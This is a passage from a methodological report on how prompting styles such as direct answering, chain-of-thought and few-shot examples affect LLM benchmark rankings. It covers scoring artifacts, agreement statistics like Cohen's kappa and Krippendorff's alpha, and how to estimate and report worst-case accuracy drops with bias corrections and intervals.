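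These correlations provide little evidence about direct answering, because the prompts differed less than their names suggest. Whether a prompt asked for reasoning depended on the benchmark rather than the prompting style. On ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, which made up half of the benchmarks, even the chain-of-thought prompts ended with the rule "Return only one capital letter" and a ban on explanations. On the mathematics problems, the other half, even the zero-shot prompt told the model to reason in up to four short steps.

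Manik and Wang separately tested four of the models on 500 ARC-Challenge questions. Average accuracy was 57.9% when the chain-of-thought prompt allowed only a letter as the reply, and 89.3% when it allowed a few steps of reasoning before a marked final line. Part of that 31-point gain came from easier answer extraction, since a second extractor applied to the same replies gave 72.9% and 92.0%, a gain of 19 points. They report only averages for this test, so the results don't show whether the four models changed order.

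The study is better evidence about worked examples. The table gives the five strongest models' scores on 500 GSM8K questions, in percent.

| Model | Zero-shot | Chain-of-thought | Few-shot chain-of-thought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 78.0 | 75.4 | 68.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 77.2 | 78.4 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.0 | 77.6 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75.2 | 74.0 | 76.2 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 67.4 | 65.6 | 71.8 |

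Gemma-4-26B-A4B fell from first to fifth when the prompt included examples, and Qwen3-8B went from 1 point behind it to 12.8 points ahead. On MATH, the correlation between the zero-shot and few-shot rankings of all seven models is only 0.5. The weighted average hides these changes because a model that loses places on one benchmark can gain them on another, and because the two Phi models come last whatever the prompt.

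Even these flips may reflect truncated replies rather than mathematical ability. Gemma-4-26B-A4B took 13.9 seconds per GSM8K question with examples in the prompt and 8.3 seconds without them, which suggests that it wrote longer replies when given examples. Manik and Wang capped every reply at 512 tokens, so some may have ended before the answer.

In an extreme case from the same study, scoring produced the ranking. The correct answer was option A for every question in the first version of its TruthfulQA data. Phi-4-Reasoning scored 99.6% with the zero-shot prompt and 100% with few-shot chain-of-thought, ahead of every Gemma model. Manik and Wang then shuffled the options and corrected the extractor and the prompt. The zero-shot score dropped to 10.0%, below the 23.8% a model would get by always choosing A, and 89% of the replies contained no readable answer. The original extractor had evidently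 been finding the letter A in replies that gave no answer.

### How firm a ranking is before the style changes

Some models would change places even if the evaluator kept the same prompt and only drew different questions. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) measured this for a ranking of eight models. Each model listed the rules and conditions in a prompt, and its score was how closely its lists matched when it got the same prompt again, which this report calls repeatability.

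Sarkar resampled the test prompts with replacement 10,000 times, scoring and ranking every model each time. The last-placed model kept its place in 99% of the usable samples and the seventh-placed model in 86%. The top two each kept theirs in 68%, and the middle four in only 27% to 48%. The ranking could therefore identify the worst model but not the best. The leader's score was based on just three prompts.

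The ranking also depended on how the results were analyzed. Sarkar had measured some combinations of model and prompt more than once, and two sensible rules for choosing which result to keep gave different scores for four of the eight models and different ranks for three. More data can't settle the order now, because the company hosting the models withdrew four of them within ten weeks.

Sarkar didn't compare prompting styles, but the same check would suit a study that does. Suppose two models swap places between direct answering and chain-of-thought. If they also swap in a third of random draws under direct answering alone, the first swap is weak evidence that style affects the ranking. The draws should be whole new sets, sampled with replacement, as Sarkar's were. Manik and Wang instead took subsets of 238 from their 500 questions and kept the MATH problems fixed. Their top configuration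 won in 926 of 1,000 subsets, but a direct test of its 1.8-point lead over the runner-up found no significant difference.

### The case that rigid scoring causes the flips

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from scoring rather than from a weakness in the models. They say a model often gives the same correct answer in different words, and a rigid scoring rule accepts only some of them. For example, a rule based on word overlap gives "Fifty years" half marks when the reference answer is "50 years". A template that produces "50 years" will then seem to make the model more accurate.

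The team tested four small open models (from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families) and three commercial ones, each with 12 prompt templates per benchmark. They scored the results once with a conventional rule and once with a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the question, the correct answer and the model's reply. The conventional rule compared option probabilities on the three multiple-choice benchmarks, measured word overlap on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, and extracted and simplified the final expression on MATH.

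The table gives the average rank correlation over all pairs of templates. Each row compares the two methods on the same models.

| Benchmark | Models | Conventional rule | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The scores themselves also became much steadier. With option probabilities, Gemma-2-9B scored between 25% and 90% on ARC-Challenge depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was about 0.5 points around an average of 90%. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but 12 scores with that standard deviation can't be more than about 2.5 points apart.)

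In Hua and colleagues' study, the judge also cut the standard deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023, from 14.1 points to 1.8, which suggests that the low variation isn't just due to newer models being more robust. The researchers also checked whether the judge was unreliable or biased. Replacing it with GPT-4o-mini hardly changed the results on ARC-Challenge. Three students marked a sample of 3,600 replies by hand, and their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's on every benchmark except NarrativeQA, where agreement was only fair to good.

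On MATH, the conventional scoring rule did as well as the judge. It recognized equivalent expressions, so it accepted both 1/2 and 0.5. An evaluator doesn't necessarily need a judge if the scoring rule accepts every correct form of the answer.

### How far the argument reaches

The largest improvements come from the multiple-choice tests. There, one method compares option probabilities without a written answer, while the other has a judge read the model's generated reply. The rise from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge therefore combines the effect of letting the model write with the effect of reading its answer better. To separate these effects, the team would also have had to score the generated replies with an ordinary extractor. Still, the result is a strong argument against ranking instruction-trained models by option probabilities when templates vary.

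Even with better scoring, model rankings still changed a lot between templates on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest of these tests. With the judge scoring answers, the average correlation between templates' rankings of the four open models was 0.50. Swapping two neighbors in a ranking of four gives a correlation of 0.8, so pairs of templates typically differed by more than one such swap. The paper's main figure for this benchmark is 0.90, but it includes the three commercial models, which raise the correlation in the same way as the always-last model in the earlier example. That figure would not help someone choosing among the four open models.

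Students graded Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA-Diamond questions and found that on 48% of the questions, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. For GPT-4.1-mini's answers on MATH, the figure was 32%. Scoring can't explain these differences because the answers themselves changed, though the changes can cancel out and leave the average score steady.

Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, found the same kind of sensitivity in a task with almost no room for scoring errors. They asked seven models whether a small set contained a given element, requested one-word answers, and varied the wording and the order of the set. Only 0.14% of more than 60 million replies were unreadable. Llama-3.3-70B answered correctly when asked whether the set (Hearts, Clubs, Spades) contained "East", but wrongly when the set was written as (Hearts, Spades, Clubs).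 Some models did better when the set came before the question, and others when it came after. Accuracy was between 94.7% and 99.9%, so the effects were small, and the study didn't test rankings. But models that do better with opposite arrangements could swap places on a harder test.

The results of Li and colleagues also limit the argument, because their flip rates of 25% to 36% with generated answers can't come from mixing in option probabilities. But they scored those answers with text patterns instead of a judge, so Hua and colleagues could fairly reply that some clear answers were misread. The same objection applies to *Brittlebench*, where typos and other small changes often reordered six open models, unless its scoring rule was equally accurate for every version of the prompt.

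Most importantly for prompting styles, Hua and colleagues varied only templates. None of their multiple-choice templates asked for written reasoning, and they never compared direct answering with chain-of-thought. Their finding gives no reason to expect that scoring with a judge would remove a ranking reversal between those two styles.

### Which flips better scoring removes

A better scoring rule can remove a ranking flip if the models gave equally good answers under both styles and the old rule missed some of them. This is likely when one model follows the requested format and another doesn't, when only some of the models learn the format from worked examples, or when option probabilities depend on whether a template labels the options with letters or numbers. Hua and colleagues report that switching between letters and numbers was enough to reverse the order of all four open models on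 ARC-Challenge.

Better scoring can't remove a change in rankings that occurs because the prompting style changed the models' answers. In mathematics, writing out the working often turns a wrong answer into a right one, so rankings can change between direct answering and chain-of-thought even with perfect scoring. They can also change when Ariel and colleagues force a short answer from a model that would otherwise have reasoned.

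A judge also cannot recover an answer that the model never reached. On GSM8K with the zero-shot prompt, Phi-4-Reasoning scored 4.2% under Manik and Wang's strict extractor and 45.4% under a lenient search of the same replies. The lenient score may still be far below what the model could do, because a 512-token limit leaves little room for long reasoning. Testing this would require a new run with a higher limit.

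An evaluator who saves every reply can test whether scoring caused a flip in the rankings by rescoring the replies with a judge or a more tolerant extractor, without running the models again. Suppose model F leads model G by 70% to 66% with direct answering, but G leads by 75% to 71% with chain-of-thought. If the judge finds that 6% of G's direct answers were correct but in the wrong format, and none of F's were, G's direct score rises to 72% and the flip disappears. If the judge changes neither direct score and confirms the chain-of-thought scores, the flip comes from the answers rather than the scoring. The evaluator can then resample the questions to see whether 4-point leads are large enough to trust.

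## What agreement between prompting styles shows

Two prompting styles can agree on each model's average score, on the ranking of models, or on which questions each model answers correctly. Agreement on every question implies equal average scores, and equal average scores imply the same ranking, but neither implication holds in reverse. Chain-of-thought prompting could add 10 points to every model's score without changing the ranking, and a model can get the same score under two styles by answering different questions correctly.

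### Equal scores from different questions

Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions twice, once directly and once with chain-of-thought, and scores 70% both times. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Overlapping successes | Unrelated successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right under both styles | 60 | 49 |
| Right only with direct answering | 10 | 21 |
| Right only with chain-of-thought | 10 | 21 |
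| Wrong under both styles | 20 | 9 |
| Agreement | 80% | 58% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.52 | 0 |

Agreement is the share of questions that a model gets right under both styles or wrong under both. If the model is right on 70% of questions under each style, and its success under one is independent of its success under the other, it will be right twice on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of questions and wrong twice on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. An agreement of 58% is therefore what chance would produce, and is not evidence of consistency.

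Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026), a study of emotional dialogue that uses kappa to compare AI coders, gives the formula

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With overlapping successes, κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative if the styles agree less often than expected by chance.

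### What the other coefficients do

Cohen's kappa compares two styles at a time. Fleiss' kappa covers any number of styles or templates, and calculates chance agreement from the overall share of right answers instead of each style's own share. Krippendorff's alpha also covers any number, and allows for missing results and graded answers. It is defined as

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

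For right-or-wrong results on many questions, alpha and Fleiss' kappa are nearly the same.

The intraclass correlation measures agreement between numerical scores, such as several models' percentages under two styles. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the models, so it is closely related to the variance components of a gauge study. The absolute version is lower when scores are generally higher under one style, while the consistency version is unaffected. Suppose three models score 50, 60 and 70 under direct answering and 60, 70 and 80 under chain-of-thought. The consistency version is 1 and the absolute version is 0.67. If an evaluator reports only "an intraclass correlation", readers can't tell which version it is.

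All chance-corrected coefficients for right-or-wrong results depend heavily on how hard the test is. If two styles each score 50% and disagree on 6 questions out of 100, with each style right on three of them, kappa is 0.88. If they each score 95% and disagree on the same number, kappa is 0.37, because two styles that are nearly always right will agree on about 90% of questions by chance. *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026), which had three language models label types of argument, found this pattern in real data. Alpha was lower in the genres where one label dominated, even though raw agreement was highest there.

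Researchers handle this in different ways. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) compared three deliberately different prompts for reading hospital discharge summaries, and excluded fields with fewer than ten positive results from its kappa summary. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) added an adjusted kappa that depends only on observed agreement. For right-or-wrong results, this is twice the agreement minus 1, so it would be 0.88 in both of the examples above. Since this is just percent agreement on a different scale, it seems simpler to report percent agreement and kappa together with both scores.

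### When one style is simply better

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with chain-of-thought and 60 with direct answering. Agreement is highest if it also solves all 60 of those questions with chain-of-thought. Agreement is then 80%, and chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56%, so kappa can be at most (0.80 − 0.56) / 0.44, or about 0.55. For the Ouro 1.4B model, which scored 78.17% on GSM8K with chain-of-thought examples and 29.87% without, kappa couldn't have exceeded 0.21.

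Kappa is 0.55 in this example, where reasoning never hurt. It is almost the same, 0.52, in the table's overlapping case, where reasoning hurt as often as it helped. Fleiss' kappa and alpha are exactly the same in both cases, because each case has 140 right answers out of 200 and 20 disagreements.

The evaluator should therefore report both the number of questions gained by reasoning (wrong directly, right with chain-of-thought) and the number lost (the reverse). These are 20 and 0 in one case and 10 and 10 in the other. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) published these counts for four models on 1,140 MMLU questions. The direct prompt asked for only a letter, and the other asked for brief step-by-step reasoning first. The last two columns are calculated from their counts and scores.

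| Model | Gained | Lost | Change in score | Agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 115 | 32 | +7.3 | 87% | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 193 | 119 | +6.5 | 73% | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98 | 72 | +2.3 | 85% | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89 | 78 | +1.0 | 85% | 0.61 |

Qwen's score rose by only 1 point, but 167 of its results changed. GPT-4.1 mini and Llama gained similar amounts overall, but Llama went from right to wrong on nearly four times as many questions. A user who switches Llama to chain-of-thought can expect it to fail on many questions it used to get right.

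McNemar's test uses only the numbers of gains and losses. If neither style were better, each changed result would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. Qwen's 89 gains out of 167 changes are compatible with that, but GPT-4.1 mini's 115 out of 147 are not. The test can't show that Qwen's answers stayed the same, though, because it compares gains with losses and doesn't measure how often results changed.

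Some gains come from formatting. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 35 unreadable replies to the direct prompt and 6 to the reasoning prompt, and Hanna and Feng counted these as wrong. Among readable replies, its accuracy was 87.15% with the direct prompt and 87.21% with the reasoning prompt. Its 2-point improvement probably came more from fewer unreadable replies than from better answers. A third count, of results that changed because one reply was unreadable, would have made this obvious.

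### The ceiling set by repeat runs

Two runs of the same prompt can also disagree, so an agreement of 80% between styles means little until the evaluator knows how often each style agrees with itself. Suppose that on one question a model is right with probability p under direct answering and q under chain-of-thought. Two direct runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², two chain-of-thought runs with probability q² + (1 − q)², and one run of each with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Averaging the first two and subtracting the third gives

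average repeat-run agreement − agreement between styles = (p − q)².

Apart from sampling error, agreement between two prompting styles can't exceed the average of their repeat-run agreements. The shortfall can't be negative because it equals the average of (p − q)² across questions, where p and q are the two styles' chances of answering a question correctly. If direct answering agrees with itself on 90% of questions and chain-of-thought on 86%, the maximum is 88%. Agreement of 87% between them would leave a shortfall of 0.01, which corresponds to a typical difference of 10 percentage points between p and q. Agreement of 70% would correspond to a typical difference of about 42 points.

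The ceiling on agreement between prompts varies a lot between models. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) asked three models to predict 340 people's answers to two survey questions, ten times with the same prompt. Alpha across the runs was 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other for GPT-5.4-mini, but at least 0.97 on both for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. An alpha of 0.58 between two prompts would therefore be close to the ceiling for GPT-5.4-mini on one question, but would show a large effect of the prompt for the other two models.

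High consistency across repeat runs doesn't imply high agreement between prompts. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* found an alpha between 0.91 and 0.94 across five repeat runs for every combination of prompt and model, but a reliability of only 0.74 for a single simulated grade.

Repeat runs are also a poor baseline when the evaluator has turned off the randomness, as Hanna and Feng did. The runs would be nearly identical, so even a trivial change of prompt would look like a real effect. A better baseline here is agreement between two templates of the same style. If two direct-answering templates agree on 86% of questions, and a direct template agrees with a chain-of-thought template on 85%, there is little reason to attribute the disagreements to style.

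### Prompt Stability Scoring

Most published work on agreement between prompts comes from social scientists who use language models to label texts. They compare the labels themselves rather than whether each label is correct, so two different wrong labels count as a disagreement. Using fewer, broader categories usually raises agreement. *Beyond Feeling Better* merged ten categories into three, and the average kappa between pairs of AI codings rose from 0.63 to 0.72.

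Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, treat each run or each prompt as a separate coder and calculate Krippendorff's alpha. They tested GPT-3.5 on 12 labeling tasks from six datasets, with up to 500 texts per task, and collected about 3.1 million labels. To measure stability within a prompt, they ran it 30 times. To measure stability between prompts, they had a separate model write ten paraphrases at each of 25 temperatures, from close rewordings to garbled ones. The required output format stayed the same throughout.

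Most tasks had high agreement across repeat runs. Agreement between prompts was often lower, and on several tasks, including judging the tone of news articles and the stance of political tweets, it fell below 0.8 or varied widely even when the paraphrases were still close to the original. Barrie and colleagues use 0.8, a common benchmark for human coders, as a reference point but not as a pass mark. Repeat-run agreement was lowest for predicting whether someone voted for Biden or Trump from a profile that left out party and ideology. These profiles contain too little information for a firm answer, so a better prompt would probably not help much.

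Formatting explained much of the instability on another task, sorting survey answers by the political issue they mention. When Barrie and colleagues removed labels in the wrong format, agreement rose sharply. The same filter barely changed the results for vote prediction. Filtering is an easy check to run before attributing instability to the wording of the prompt. The rise in agreement also supports the argument by Hua and colleagues that scoring causes much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts.

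The experiment cost about $158, and samples of 2% of the data recovered the main trends for most datasets. An evaluator who already saves every reply could calculate alpha between styles at no extra cost.

### Inter-Prompt Reliability

*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (Liu, 2026) proposes a simpler measure, the percentage of items that get the same label under two prompts, averaged over all pairs of prompts. Liu wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning for each of two tasks, half formal and half conversational, and ran them on GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero. One task was to classify 500 questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a person or a number. The other was to rate the truth of 1,200 political claims on a six-point scale.

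On the question task, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% across the prompts, and Llama's ranged from 39.2% to 75.6%. GPT-4o mini gave the same label under two different prompts 71% of the time on average. Some prompts with low accuracy still produced the same labels as other prompts on up to 71% of the questions, so agreement was an unreliable guide to accuracy.

Liu concludes that the fact-checking task was much more stable, and says the models showed "stubborn consistency", meaning that they gave the same wrong answer however the prompt was phrased. The data support this only weakly. Liu's main measure gives partial credit for nearby grades, and two random grades on the six-grade scale would score 0.61 on average. When Liu counted only identical grades, pairs of prompts agreed between 46% and 71% of the time, so even the best pair only matched GPT-4o mini's average on the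 question task. Liu's evidence for stability is that these percentages varied little between pairs, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 to 0.06, but this would also be true if all the pairs agreed rarely.

Taking a majority vote over several prompts raised agreement. On the question task, votes from different sets of five prompts matched on nearly 90% of GPT-4o mini's labels, and votes from sets of ten matched on 95%. Some of this agreement may come from overlap, since two random sets of ten from the same 20 prompts share five on average. Accuracy also rose by about 9%, though Liu warns that voting can reinforce an error that most prompts share.

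### Twelve templates, checked by hand

Hua and colleagues measured agreement on whether answers were right or wrong, which is closer to what a benchmark evaluator needs. Their hand-marked sample covers answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under 12 prompt templates. The answers come from Gemma-2 for the three multiple-choice benchmarks and from GPT-4.1-mini for the other three, which include SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

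| Benchmark | Fleiss' kappa | Same result under all 12 templates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.77 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.73 | 80% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.67 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.73 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.79 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | 0.79 | 88% |
| Combined | 0.81 | 73% |

The combined kappa of 0.81 is higher than the kappa for any single benchmark because it pools easy and hard tests. Suppose two templates agree on 94% of the questions in each of two tests, and a model scores 90% on one and 10% on the other. Kappa is 0.67 on each test. When the tests are pooled, the model scores 50%, so chance agreement falls from 82% to 50% and kappa rises to 0.88, although no answer has changed. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) gives this explanation for a pooled kappa in its own data. The average of the six separate kappas, 0.74, is a fairer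 summary of Hua and colleagues' results.

Kappa and the last column can also give different impressions of the same benchmark. If 11 templates get a question right and one gets it wrong, 55 of the 66 pairs of templates agree, but the question fails the stricter test used in the last column. Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on whether answers are correct. That is reasonable for ARC-Challenge but hard to accept for GPQA-Diamond, despite its kappa of 0.67.

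### Similar prompts and dissimilar styles

Agreement among close paraphrases is weak evidence that a result doesn't depend on the prompt, because the paraphrases share most of the features that could have affected the result. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* cautions that near-identical paraphrases hide error. Agreement is weak evidence for the same reason in Liu's study, where one person wrote all the prompts, and among Barrie and colleagues' paraphrases at low temperatures.

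Agreement between direct answering and chain-of-thought is stronger evidence than agreement between two similar prompts. Psychologists trust a measurement of anxiety more when a questionnaire and an observer's rating give similar results than when two versions of the questionnaire do, because people who misreport their feelings will do so on both versions. Likewise, an error in written reasoning can't affect a direct answer, and a model that guesses correctly when answering directly may reach a different answer when it works through the problem. When both styles give the same result, it is therefore unlikely to be due to a reasoning error or a lucky guess.

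The two styles have to differ in practice. Ariel and colleagues found that when the models they tested reasoned in their "direct" answers to mathematics questions, they were only 6 to 8 points less accurate than with chain-of-thought. High agreement on those questions would mostly mean that two chains of thought reached the same answer, so an evaluator should also calculate agreement for forced answers, or for short answers alone.

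### Agreement on the wrong answer

Even agreement between very different prompting styles doesn't show that an answer is right, because both answers come from the same model and can reflect the same errors learned in training. If a model has learned the wrong year for a treaty, it will probably give that year both when it answers directly and when it reasons step by step first. Agreement is better evidence against calculation mistakes than against gaps in the model's knowledge.

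The more often two styles make the same errors, the less a user can trust an answer on which they agree. Suppose the 100 questions in the first table each have four options. With unrelated successes, both styles are wrong on 9 questions, and if they pick independently among the three wrong options, they choose the same one on about 3. They then give the same answer 52 times, and 49 of those answers (94%) are right. With overlapping successes, both are wrong on 20 questions. If a shared false belief leads them to the same wrong option on 15 of these, they give the same answer 75 times, but only 60 of those answers (80%) are right, even though kappa is higher than in the first case.

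In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) studied majority votes by panels of different language models acting as judges. They argue that judges with similar training may agree for the same wrong reason. In one example, every judge preferred the same reply, but the human label was for the other. Changes such as swapping the order of the replies had an unusually large effect on that item. Two prompting styles used with the same model have even more in common than two models, so this caution should apply to them at least as strongly.

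The usual checks against human judgment can also miss a shared bias. In the simulated data from the tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, the models' combined grades agreed with trained human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. But the models gave longer answers an extra 0.23 points, on a 0-to-5 scale, for each standard deviation of length. The tutorial built this bias into the data, and neither the reliability coefficients nor the agreement with humans revealed it. Benchmarks with an answer key avoid this problem because an evaluator can check correctness directly instead of inferring it from agreement.

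### When disagreement reveals two abilities

If direct answering and chain-of-thought prompting draw on different abilities, results might agree almost perfectly within each style even though they often differ between the two.

*Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example from models that answer questions about images. When asked which of two objects is in front, a model answering directly can use the image. With chain-of-thought, it first writes a sentence such as "the hexagon is on top", and Zhang found that open models then mostly follow the sentence instead of the image. To test this, Zhang replaced photographs with their mirror images, which swaps left and right. On a scale where 100 means that the answer always follows the image, seven open models averaged 69.6 when they answered directly and 3.4 when they were given their own written reasoning about the original photograph,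 without its conclusion.

The length of the reasoning doesn't explain this. When Zhang replaced the reasoning with neutral sentences about the history of paper, in a separate turn before the answer, accuracy stayed within 2.3 points of direct answering. Direct answering therefore tests how well these models read a spatial relation from an image, while chain-of-thought tests how well they describe it in words and use the description. Which method gave higher accuracy depended on the model. On drawings designed to rule out shortcuts based on size or height, chain-of-thought raised InternVL3-8B's accuracy by 4.8 points and lowered Molmo-7B-D's by 13.1.

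Other models have both abilities. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and Gemini-4-Argon followed the new image when it contradicted what they had written, so low agreement between styles in one model is no reason to expect it in another.

Agreement coefficients don't show whether two prompting styles measure different abilities or the test is unreliable, but it often helps to examine the questions that models get wrong only when they reason first. Zhang examined 3,014 questions that models got right when answering directly but wrong with chain-of-thought. In 57% of them, the reasoning ended in a false statement about the image. In another 24%, the statement was true but the model chose the wrong option, mostly when the question reversed the relation, for example by asking what was behind instead of in front. An evaluator who finds a consistent pattern like this has reason to report the two styles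 as separate measurements. If the questions have nothing in common and the model gets many of them right on a rerun, run-to-run variation is the likelier explanation.

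## How to estimate and report the worst-case drop

A worst-case drop depends on both the model and the prompts the evaluator tried. If another evaluator with an equally reasonable list of prompts would find a very different drop, the figure mostly reflects the first evaluator's choice of prompts.

In the experiments by Li and colleagues, all three models had a lowest score of 50.5% on both XSTest and ToxiGen, although their highest scores on XSTest ranged from 89.8% to 93.3%. Three different models are unlikely to be weak to exactly the same degree. A model that always gave the same answer would score about 50% on a balanced test with two possible answers, so the worst set-ups probably pushed every model into a single answer. If so, the lowest scores reflect a fault in the set-ups and show almost nothing about how the models differ.

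### The choice of reference style

In the three-model example, every model scores lowest with zero-shot direct answering. The table shows how far each model's lowest score is below its score with each of two possible reference styles.

| Model | Drop from chain-of-thought | Relative drop | Drop from few-shot direct | Relative drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 25% | 4 | 6.3% |
| B | 29 | 34.5% | 2 | 3.5% |
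| C | 20 | 33.3% | 10 | 20% |

With chain-of-thought as the reference, B looks the least robust. A and C lose the same number of points, but C's relative drop is close to B's because C loses a third of a much lower score. With few-shot direct answering as the reference, B looks the most robust on both measures. With zero-shot direct answering as the reference, every drop is zero.

A developer could therefore truthfully advertise B's "2-point worst-case drop". To prevent this, the evaluator should name the reference style before running the test and explain the choice, for example that the developer recommends this style or that most users rely on it. The absolute drop is easier to interpret than the relative drop because it is the number of extra wrong answers per 100 questions. Readers can calculate the relative drop if the report also gives the reference score.

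### Why the lowest score is too low

Suppose ten styles all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the evaluator tests each on a separate set of 200 questions. Each score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 points. Some styles will get easier questions than others by chance, and the evaluator reports the lowest score. That score averages 1.54 standard errors below 70%, or about 65%, by the formula for the best of K set-ups with the sign reversed, even though all ten styles are equally accurate.

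Evaluators normally use the same questions for every style, which reduces the bias because an unusually hard set lowers all the scores together and doesn't affect which is lowest. If ρ is the correlation between the results of any two styles, only a share 1 − ρ of the variance contributes to differences between them, and the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives an expression of the same form for the highest of several noisy scores.

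| Styles tried | Average lowest score, separate questions | Average lowest score, shared questions with ρ = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 68.2% | 68.8% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| 10 | 65.0% | 66.8% |
| 100 | 61.9% | 64.9% |

A correlation of 0.6 is plausible but a little optimistic for very different styles. In Hanna and Feng's MMLU experiment, the kappa between direct and chain-of-thought results ranged from 0.40 to 0.61. Kappa is close to the correlation when the two scores are similar.

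The worst-case drop has the same bias. If the reference is one of the ten equally good styles, its score averages 70%, so the average drop is 3.2 points on shared questions. If the evaluator uses the highest-scoring style as the reference, the average drop rises to 6.3 points, because luck raises the highest score as well as lowering the lowest. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of the same bias at the top of leaderboards, points out that the bias comes from sampling noise and therefore persists on private benchmarks.

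The bias is smaller when the styles truly differ. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the overstatement for the best of K candidates, and the same expression applies to the worst:

bias = (1 − h²) × (standard deviation of the measured scores) × (average maximum of K standard normals),

where h² is the share of the variance in measured scores that reflects true differences. Suppose ten styles have measured scores with a standard deviation of 5 points, of which sampling noise would produce only 2. Then 1 − h² is about 0.16, and the lowest score is about 1.2 points too low. A 29-point drop between chain-of-thought and direct answering in mathematics is therefore in little danger from this bias, whereas a 3-point drop among ten similar prompts could be nothing else.

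### Finding the worst style on one half and measuring it on the other

Separating the questions used for choosing from those used for scoring corrects the lowest score as well as the highest. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) notes that this precaution matters even though nobody trains the model on the questions. For the worst style, the steps are:

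1. Split the questions at random into two halves.
2. Find the lowest-scoring style on the first half.
3. Measure the drop from the reference to that style on the second half.
4. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two drops.

With ten equally good styles, the average drop would then be zero, as it should be.

Finding the worst style from only half the questions is less reliable, so the evaluator will sometimes pick the second-worst one. The split estimate is therefore slightly too small on average, while the ordinary estimate is too large, so reporting both gives a rough range for the true drop. If the same style is worst in both halves, the two estimates are equal.

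Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, use many random splits of the questions to evaluate prompts found by an automatic search. They first freeze the list of candidates. In each split, one part determines each candidate's weight and the other supplies the scores. Every candidate gets some weight, because a choice that jumps from one prompt to another would undermine the method's confidence intervals.

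The main experiments weight each style in proportion to e^(score/τ), with τ = 1 and scores between 0 and 1. An evaluator could adapt this to the worst style by reversing the sign of the exponent, so that low scores get more weight, but would also need a smaller τ. With τ = 1, styles scoring 80% and 60% would get weights of 0.45 and 0.55, so the result would be close to a plain average. A τ of 0.02 would put almost all the weight on the lower-scoring style, though the intervals would probably become less reliable as the weights approached all-or-nothing.

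### An interval for the drop

An evaluator can calculate the standard error of a drop from the one-sided counts. If the model gets g questions right only under the reference style and l only under the other, out of N in total, the drop is (g − l)/N, and its standard error is

√(g + l − (g − l)²/N) / N.

If 25 of 500 answers change from correct to incorrect and another 25 change the other way, the drop is zero with a standard error of 1.4 points. If both scores were 70%, treating them as independent would give a standard error of 2.9 points, about twice as large, which could hide a real difference.

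Resampling is simpler when each question has several runs. In a procedure from the engineering blog of Indeed, the job-search company, you draw questions at random with replacement, keep all the runs of each chosen question under both prompts, and recalculate the difference. You repeat this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In Indeed's simulations, such intervals for a single accuracy score contained the true value about 95% of the time. Resampling the runs within each question as well made the intervals too wide.

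A majority vote over the runs doesn't measure how often a user who asks once gets the right answer. A model that is right 70% of the time on every two-choice question would be right 78% of the time by a majority vote of three runs.

The table shows the method's results on the mathematics and biology questions of MMLU-Pro, from five runs with five solved examples in every prompt. Each value is chain-of-thought accuracy minus direct accuracy in percentage points, with a 95% interval.

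| Model | Mathematics | Biology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.3 (39.3 to 45.1) | 4.7 (2.3 to 7.2) |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.6 (5.7 to 9.5) | −17.4 (−19.9 to −14.8) |
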